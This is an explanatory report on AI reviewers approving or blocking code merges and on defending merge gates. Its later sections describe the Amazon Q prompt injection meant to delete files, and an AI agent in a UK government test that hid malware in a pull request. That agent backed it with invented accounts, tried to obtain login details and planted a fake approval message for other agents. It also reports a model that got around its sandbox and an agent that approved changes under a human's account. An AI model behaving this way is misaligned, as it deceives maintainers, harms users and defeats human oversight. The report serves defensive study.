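Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) summarises a September article from the news site The New Stack. According to the summary, every OpenAI engineer's pull request goes through an automated security review that can block the merge without human intervention. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the block, so it is unknown who can overrule the reviewer, how often it blocks good code, and whether a person still has to approve the changes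 it lets through.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and that nobody can assume the code is correct or the agent trustworthy. They present automated review as one check among several. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's model reviewed all internal pull requests and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could see the whole repository than when it saw only the diff. It was part of the same Codex model that wrote the code.

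### What Claude Ship may approve or merge

Anthropic launched Claude Ship in late November 2026 for repositories on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts:

| Part | What it does | Effect on the merge gate |
|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Looks for faults and posts them on the pull request | None, unless the team builds its own check |
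| PR Steward (beta) | Repairs failing tests, merge conflicts and faults that reviewers found | Cannot approve or merge, but its commits can make approvals stale |
| Claude Approvals (beta) | Applies the team's approval policy | Can approve where the policy allows, and a team can make its check compulsory |

According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, the policy is a file in the repository that can set how many people must approve changes to a given path and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply to one pull request, the strictest applies, so a change to both help pages and refunds must meet the stricter of their rules. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so developers can't use a pull request to loosen the rules that apply to it.

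The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with a suitable policy and GitHub's auto-merge turned on, Claude Approvals can approve a pull request and GitHub can merge it without a person touching the change.

*Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) describes the risk groups that Anthropic uses internally. Changes to written instructions may need no human approval, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two. Spargo adds that an organisation can decide whether the author counts as one of the required people. If the author counts, a change may meet a requirement for one human approval without another person reviewing it.

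"Written instructions" probably means documentation, but prompt files are written instructions too. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports having an approval policy but criticises the permissive starter policy because it doesn't protect the files that steer agents. If a team lets Claude approve changes to any text file, Claude could approve a new rule in AGENTS.md that tells agents to skip permission checks.

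Anthropic's position has changed quickly. When it introduced Code Review in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approval was "still a human call". Its guidance for engineering teams, *AI in the PR review loop*, still tells them to require a person's approval if they want to separate the duties of writing and approving code.

Smaller companies sell similar tools. Cursor's approval agents approve pull requests that meet a team's criteria and send the rest to reviewers, according to a copy of the documentation published in June by Tech Dev Notes (2026). The documentation also includes a warning that the agents "do not replace a full code review".

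### The same change at two gates

Let H be the number of independent people who have approved the current version and n the required number. Let a be 1 if the AI reviewer has approved and 0 if it has not. If the AI reviewer can only block, the platform allows the merge when

H ≥ n and the AI reviewer has not blocked the change.

If the AI reviewer's approval counts, the condition is

H + a ≥ n.

If an AI reviewer can block a merge but its approval doesn't count toward the required number, any change that passes would also have passed without it. If its approval does count, the gate lets through everything that people alone could have approved, plus changes that too few people have approved.

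The table applies both conditions to the partial refund feature.

| What has happened | AI can only block, n = 1 | AI approval counts, n = 1 | AI can only block, n = 2 | AI approval counts, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds no fault, no person has approved | No merge | Merge | No merge | No merge |
| AI finds no fault, one colleague approves | Merge | Merge | No merge | Merge |
| AI finds the missing manager check, one colleague approves | No merge | Merge | No merge | No merge |
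| AI finds the missing manager check, two colleagues approve | No merge | Merge | No merge | Merge |

If a merge requires only one approval, the AI reviewer's approval can replace that of the only independent person. In the third row, the AI reviewer finds the fault but cannot stop the merge, because it can only withhold its own approval and the colleague has already given the one required.

Requiring two approvals guarantees that at least one comes from an independent person, even if the AI gives the other. The gate then usually works like human review with an AI reviewer that can block the merge, except that a second colleague can overrule the AI by approving the change. However, the team may think it has two human reviewers when it has one.

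Anthropic's guidance recommends a more direct solution: requiring approval from a code owner, giving every path an owner and making sure all the owners are people. The AI reviewer's approval then can't replace a code owner's, however many approvals are required.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose that out of 100 faulty changes, a human reviewer would approve 30 and the AI reviewer would approve 45. The first figure is an assumption, and the second is the lowest share of wrong patches that any model accepted in the Django experiment. Suppose also that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

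- With the human reviewer alone, 30 faulty changes get through.
- If the AI reviewer can also block, 13 or 14 get through (0.30 × 45).
- If one approval is enough and people look only at what the AI reviewer declines, about 61 get through (45 + 0.30 × 55).

The last figure may be too high, because a person who has seen the AI reviewer's objections would probably approve fewer of the remaining 55. But even if that person rejected all 55, 45 would still get through, more than with the human reviewer alone. The second figure is probably too low, because people and AI reviewers are likely to miss some of the same faults.

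### Overrides, missing reviews and borrowed accounts

An AI reviewer that can block merges will also block some good changes. If a team submits 1,000 good changes a month and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of them, someone has to release 50. If developers can release their own changes, the block is only advisory. A second person should decide whether to release each change and record the reason, as with any other bypass.

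The gate must also work when the review fails to run. Anthropic's Code Review adds a check to a pull request that always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks a merge. Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review* explains how a team can build its own block by reading the number of serious findings from the result. But a review can time out, and once an organisation has used up its monthly budget, Code Review skips the pull request and posts a comment. A script that blocks only when serious findings are reported would let those changes through. It should instead require a completed review of the current commit with no serious findings.

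An AI system's approval sometimes counts even though no administrator has allowed it to. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial start-up Bashi AI. During a period when merges required a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals recorded under Manji's GitHub account on his engineers' pull requests. Of the 263 merges in that period, 71 (27%) had no other approval.

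GitHub recorded the approvals as Manji's. He kept no record of which ones he had decided himself and which he had left to the agent, so even he could not tell them apart. Requiring a human code owner would not have helped, because the account belonged to a person. Agents need their own accounts, and Anthropic advises teams to keep code owners' login details away from agents.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

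The field data show more about what happened to pull requests than about missed defects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and co-authors, 2026) analysed 3,109 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev collection. To compare similar pull requests, the study looked at the 2,456 that had received comments but no formal decision.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
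|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Pull requests with comments from both human and AI reviewers were merged 61% to 68% of the time, between the rates for those with comments from only one kind. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI reviewers should support human reviewers, not replace them. The advice is sensible, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it, because a good reviewer lowers the merge rate by finding bad changes. A pull request with no human comments may also belong to a project whose maintainer has lost interest.

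The researchers also examined the comments on the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviewers and closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it concerned a serious problem such as a crash, a security hole or poor design. On 59 of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments were useful by this definition, which suggests that many comments wasted the author's time. The researchers did not examine comments on merged pull requests for comparison, so the result doesn't show that unhelpful comments caused anyone to abandon a pull request. They also identified useful comments by keyword, which can miss some. In addition, 36 of the 98 pull requests had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which does a narrower job than a general reviewer.

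The paper cites another analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. The comments they didn't act on are not all false alarms, because developers can ignore a correct comment. The data are also older than the current products.

Anthropic reports far better results for its own reviewer, Code Review. In The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces AI-Powered Code Review to Ease Developer Workloads*, the company says its engineers considered less than 1% of the findings incorrect. It also says that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. If both figures are right, Code Review raises few false alarms and finds more to comment on than Anthropic's human reviewers did. Neither figure shows how many faults it misses, which matters more for a reviewer that can approve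 a merge.

Datadog, which makes tools for monitoring software, came closer to measuring this. It ran OpenAI's Codex on pull requests that had led to past incidents and asked its engineers whether the comments would have helped. According to 3L3C's *AI Code Review at Scale*, the feedback could have made a difference in more than ten cases, or about 22%. People had presumably let these changes through, so an AI reviewer that could block merges might have prevented some of the incidents. But it would have missed nearly four fifths of them, and if it could also approve merges, it might have let those changes through without human review. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have seemed at the time. The test covered only harmful changes, so it didn't measure the rate of false alarms.

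Anthropic reports that on the team that builds Claude Code, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If merges exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the improvement may have other causes.

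### The case against a person on every change

Companies that sell AI reviewers make the most direct case for no longer having a person review every change. Anthropic says in its launch post for Claude Ship, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, that most teams want a person to approve every change, which is "easy to keep up with when people write every line". Claude writes most of the code on Anthropic's Claude Code team. According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, teams that keep their old approval gates lose much of the time that coding agents save.

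Besides queues, the argument for AI approval is that many human reviews are cursory. Anthropic says its customers report that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", and at the company in He and colleagues' study, more than two thirds of human reviews were silent approvals. If a colleague approves a help page without opening it, the shop loses only a misleading record by removing his approval. *Auto-approval*, from the documentation of cubic, another AI reviewer, adds that people could then spend their time on security, data and product logic.

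AI review is also more consistent in some ways. People check less when they are tired, whereas an AI reviewer can make the same checks on every pull request, even if its findings vary between runs. Anthropic's Code Review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25 per review, so a company with 1,000 pull requests a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month for reviewing each one once, or more if it reviews every push.

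A correction to Anthropic's API documentation is a good example for these advocates, since few people would want a senior engineer to spend half an hour on it. A customer misread a page about usage data, and a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was working on a fix. Claude opened a pull request, Code Review found nothing serious, and a documentation reviewer signed off. The correction then passed Claude Approvals and went live that evening.

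### The case for keeping one

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may repeat its own mistake. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent are both Codex, and Anthropic uses Claude for both. Separate sessions of the same model did catch real bugs in the Bun rewrite, but approval from the model that wrote the code is weaker evidence than approval from an equally skilled reviewer that tends to miss different mistakes.

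The risk grows when agents also respond to the review. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how, on the Claude Code team, when a reviewer finds a fault, an agent can fix it before the author returns to the pull request. Osmani finds this more productive and enjoyable because he can stay focused on other work. But if the reviewer is also an AI and the policy allows it, the review could finish without the author reading the final version.

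A separate objection is that an AI reviewer can't be held accountable, and better models would not change that. It can't take responsibility for a faulty refund page or be available next year to explain why it approved the code. The requester could accept responsibility, but independent review is supposed to prevent the same person from both requesting a change and answering for it.

Trębacz is also concerned that people who stop reading code will stop understanding it. In the transcript of her talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, she warns of a point where "we produce so much code that we stop understanding what is actually happening". She wants AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. A company that uses AI to remove people from routine review may save time for months, but then have no engineer who knows the code when it needs one.

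Finally, a reviewer can judge some changes only by knowing their purpose. In an invented example from Anthropic's guidance, a page on an insurer's website requests data every time it redraws. The code works, but the written plan says the page must store the data, because an older system can handle only 50 requests a second. An AI reviewer that reads the plan can find this fault, which a person who sees only the diff would probably miss. But if the requirement was never written down, for example if only the payments team remembers the shop's limit on refunds, the AI reviewer has nothing to compare the code with.

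### Which changes could go without a human reviewer?

These objections are much stronger for a change to refund code than for a spelling correction, where they are weak. People approve changes without reading them, which is a good reason to ask them to review fewer, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer can judge the important ones.

Mawer proposes that classifiers, AI systems that sort changes by risk, should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. At the shop, people would write fixed rules that require a human reviewer for refund code but not for help pages. The AI reviewer could send an unusual help page to a person, but could not exempt a refund change from human review. Its mistakes could waste a reviewer's time but not reduce the protection that people had chosen. But a trivial change to the refunds folder, such as a corrected comment, would still have to wait for a person.

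Before letting an AI reviewer approve even changes to help pages, the shop can run it without letting it approve or block merges. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, and cubic has a similar mode. People still review every change, preferably before seeing the AI reviewer's decision, and the shop counts how often they find a serious fault in a change the AI reviewer would have approved.

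By the same sampling calculation as for Bun, the shop would need a trial of 300 help page changes without a serious fault to be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1%. At 20 changes a week, that takes 15 weeks. The result doesn't apply to refund code or to a new version of the model.

The shop should then record these merges as exempt from human review. If the record contains only "approved", an auditor may assume that a person read the change.

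## Merge gates under attack: Amazon Q in 2025 and a maintainer in 2026

A merge gate also has to stop people and agents who try to get harmful code past it. In July 2025 an outsider used an access token to get malicious code into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. A year later an AI agent in a British government test had no such token for the project it attacked, so it tried to persuade the maintainer to merge its code.

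### A token with too much permission

The Amazon Q extension adds the assistant to Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the extension's build configuration, the settings for automatically turning its code into a finished product. A token is a secret string that lets a program act on GitHub without a person logging in. The attacker used this token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

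The inserted code contained a prompt, or plain-language instructions to the assistant. Vulners' vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, says the code would have called Amazon Q's command-line tool. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the attacker wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources, which AWS's bulletin does not mention.

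None of Amazon's controls stopped the malicious code before it reached customers, but a syntax error kept it from running, and AWS concluded that it had changed nothing on customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Existing installations still contained the code, so AWS told customers to update them, along with any copies they had adapted.

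In the first version of the bulletin, on 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that the issue had not affected end-users. By 25 July it had revised the bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed the code with the extension. The two versions are compatible if "affected" means "harmed", but a customer who read only the first might not have realised that the code was on their computer.

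### Why the gate has to cover tokens

Accounts of how the attacker got in differ. Nudge Security mentions a pull request, and BeyondMachines, a security news site, suspects an automated or poorly governed process for accepting contributions. AWS's explanation deserves the most weight because the company could examine its own systems. But AWS did not disclose in its bulletin whether the repository required reviews. Either the repository had no such rule, or the attacker bypassed it.

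AWS called the code "unapproved" in its first bulletin, so a rule requiring approval for every commit to the released branch, including commits made with tokens, would probably have blocked it. If a team requires two colleagues to approve each change but lets a build token push straight to the main branch, an attacker with the token can bypass the review that the team's own developers have to wait for.

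The automatic release removed another chance to catch the code. The payment card rule on manual reviews requires management approval, which might have caught it, since even a manager who only checked whether a review existed would have found none.

In a statement quoted by BeyondMachines, AWS called the weakness "a known issue" in two repositories but did not say how long it had known. A team that discovers a token with too much permission should replace it immediately, because an attacker may find it before the next scheduled clean-up.

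### Prompts that ship with a product

A reviewer or scanning tool that looks for dangerous commands in code could overlook instructions in plain English, which an assistant with access to someone's files may still act on. A bad line in the shop's AGENTS.md affects the shop's own agents, but a prompt in a released product runs on customers' computers with their permissions, where the shop cannot easily stop it.

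Prompts that ship with a product therefore need the same code-owner approval as the code around them. They also need testing. A reviewer can run the assistant with the new prompt in an isolated environment full of dummy files and check what it reads, changes and deletes.

In its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, the software security organisation OWASP similarly advises teams to treat the instruction files in a repository as "security-critical configuration" and to review changes to them as strictly as changes to the build and release system. It adds that an agent should not change its own instruction files without a developer's explicit approval.

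Other configuration files can be dangerous too. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that software behind Amazon Q's plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user opened the project and chose to trust it. A reviewer who skips such files because they "aren't code" could miss this kind of attack.

### An agent with two false identities

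The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

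In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's analysis from the security company Socket, reports that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that compromising a real open-source project would help it enter the simulated network. It opened a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but concealed malicious code, then invented people to vouch for it.

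Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanning program, and interviewed Sinan Can Demir, the computer science student in Texas who noticed the malicious code. Demir had no role in the project. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for code he could improve to strengthen his CV. He posted a public warning on the project's page.

The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to support its own reply. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes this as manufacturing "apparent community support". Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" his accusation. The maintainer eventually rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

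### What the refusal rested on

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the Reuters account shows that an outsider found it first. Demir examined the code himself instead of trying to decide which commenters sounded most convincing. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran it in an isolated environment and used Claude to help him assess it. Both steps supported his suspicion, and the maintainer also confirmed that the change contained malware.

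The isolation protected Demir. Gooding reports that the agent briefly gained control inside Demir's test environment but did not escape or obtain any credentials.

The refusal therefore rested on evidence about the code, which more friendly comments from the agent could not outweigh. But no rule ensured that anyone would gather that evidence, and a project cannot count on a student having the time and skill to spot malware. AISI writes that the narrow margin in several cases depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

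The agent also changed the code after Demir's warning and claimed it had left the malicious part in by accident. Anyone who looked only at the latest version might have thought Demir was wrong. The maintainer needed to know which version Demir had tested, which a commit hash in the warning would have shown.

The incident does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI stresses that it saw few cases, under conditions not available to the public. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. It is unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

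Later experiments give some reason for concern about agents' restraint. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed in July that a model told to post its results only to Slack had got around its sandbox and opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository.

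A merge gate therefore has to work even if an agent ignores its instructions. AISI (2026) applies the same principle to its own tests, where the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Counting people instead of accounts

The agent's two accounts lacked write permission, so their approvals would not have counted toward any required number of approvals on myNetwork. The agent used them to influence the maintainer. It also sent emails that, according to SC Media, were partly an attempt to steal the login details it needed to merge the change itself. An approval from a stolen maintainer account would have counted.

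A maintainer working alone could also give write permission to a fake contributor. If they want a second reviewer, they may well choose someone who has fixed bugs and answered questions politely for months. Gooding points out that an agent can produce both the contribution history and the community feedback that maintainers rely on to judge strangers. It could do this on many projects at once.

The condition for GitHub's merge gate, |A(h) − (R ∪ C)| ≥ n, counts people, but a platform sees only accounts. Let B(h) be the accounts that approved version h, V the accounts that the team has linked to a known person, and p(b) the person behind account b. Then

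A(h) = { p(b) : b is in both B(h) and V }.

The team ignores unverified accounts and counts each remaining person once. Suppose three accounts approve a change, but one agent controls two of them and only the third belongs to a verified colleague. A simple count gives three approvals, but A(h) contains one person, so a change that needs two approvals cannot be merged.

A company can verify its approvers by linking each account to a staff record and requiring the company login. This is harder for an open-source project because many contributors use pseudonyms for good reasons. Before the project lets someone approve code, existing maintainers should have evidence from outside the platform that the account belongs to a separate person, but they don't need a legal name. This will exclude some honest contributors from approving code, though they can still submit and comment on it.

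Verifying the account's owner does not prove that the owner made each decision. At Bashi AI, a coding agent gave approvals under the technical lead's account. For sensitive code, the shop could require approvers to confirm each approval with a physical security key that the agent cannot operate.

The gate must also ignore claims of approval in ordinary text. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), shows that the agent left a fake bot message saying its pull request had been approved. The message was there for other AI agents to read. An agent that prepares merges for a team should take approvals from the platform's records, never from comments.

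### Credentials that fit the task

OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. A thief can use a stolen token for at most an hour if it expires after an hour, but can use a permanent one until somebody notices. For agents that run automatically on pull requests, OWASP advises minimum permissions, isolation from production secrets and an approval step before the agents can push commits or change workflows.

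The online shop could divide the permissions like this:

| Credential | What it needs to do | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read the repository and push to its own branch | Push to the main branch, approve changes or edit the gate's rules |
| AI reviewer | Read the pull request and post comments | Change code or read the keys for releasing software |
| Build system | Read the approved version | Write to the repository |
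| Release system | Publish the finished program | Change the code or the approval records |

The separation limits what an attacker can do with any single token. Someone who steals the build system's token could copy the shop's private code but could not add to it.

Narrow credentials take time to set up, and agents will sometimes stop because they lack a permission. A developer may then be tempted to give the agent her own login, which usually allows far more. To avoid this, the organization needs a quick way to grant one extra permission for one task.

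### Bypasses and alerts

A permanent bypass gives an attacker a way around the gate, even after the team has forgotten why the bypass exists. One example is the exemption some GitHub teams gave Copilot before it could sign commits. The shop should remove people, bots and tokens from the bypass list and grant exceptions for one change at a time.

Some automated jobs can work without a permanent exception to the merge gate. For example, a bot that updates the version number before each release can open a pull request, which a person can approve in a minute. A team that relies on SLSA's exception for trusted robots should make sure that the robot's token cannot also change program code.

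The alerts that GitHub recommends for bypass attempts should also cover direct pushes to the main branch and changes to the gate's rules. They must reach someone who cannot make such changes. Otherwise, an administrator who switches off the approval rule may be the only person who receives the alert.

An alert cannot undo a merge, and it may come late. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the test runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor agents while they work and block actions outside the task.

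The shop can also set its release system to check, before building a new version, that every change since the previous one has a valid approval record, and to stop if any record is missing. A commit made with a stolen token might then reach the main branch, but it would not reach customers. A similar check might have kept the malicious prompt out of Amazon's release, if the attacker could not also change the check.

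### Emergency merges

Sometimes a team cannot wait for a normal review. If refunds stop working at a shop on a Friday evening, the team should first try to restore the last working version, since colleagues have already reviewed that code. This won't help if, for example, the fault comes from a change at the bank, and the team may then need a new fix at once.

A workable procedure could have these steps:

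1. The engineer on call declares an emergency and records the reason.
2. A second engineer on call, who did not request or steer the fix, reads it and allows one exact version through the gate.
3. The permission expires after the merge, or after an hour if nobody uses it.
4. The platform records both names and the commit hash, and alerts the payments team.
5. On the next working day, an independent reviewer examines the fix with the task and the session log. If the reviewer rejects it, the team repairs or removes it.

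Neither the Amazon Q compromise nor the attack on myNetwork involved an emergency merge, so the case for this procedure rests on reasoning rather than a record of success. The second engineer's quick review will miss some faults, but it makes it harder for one person, or an attacker with one stolen account, to get code into the product by inventing an emergency.

If a very small team has only one engineer available, that engineer can merge the fix alone but should record it as unreviewed until someone else has examined it. Review afterwards does not satisfy SLSA level 4, and a fix that goes live before any review also breaks the payment card rule.

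Attackers benefit from pressure to act quickly. SC Media reports that the agent kept insisting that the maintainer merge its change. Only people on the on-call rota should therefore be able to start the emergency procedure, and a message from an agent or outside contributor should not trigger it.

The later review also needs a deadline, because few people will want to read Friday's code once refunds work again. The shop can enforce the deadline by blocking the next ordinary release until the review is complete.
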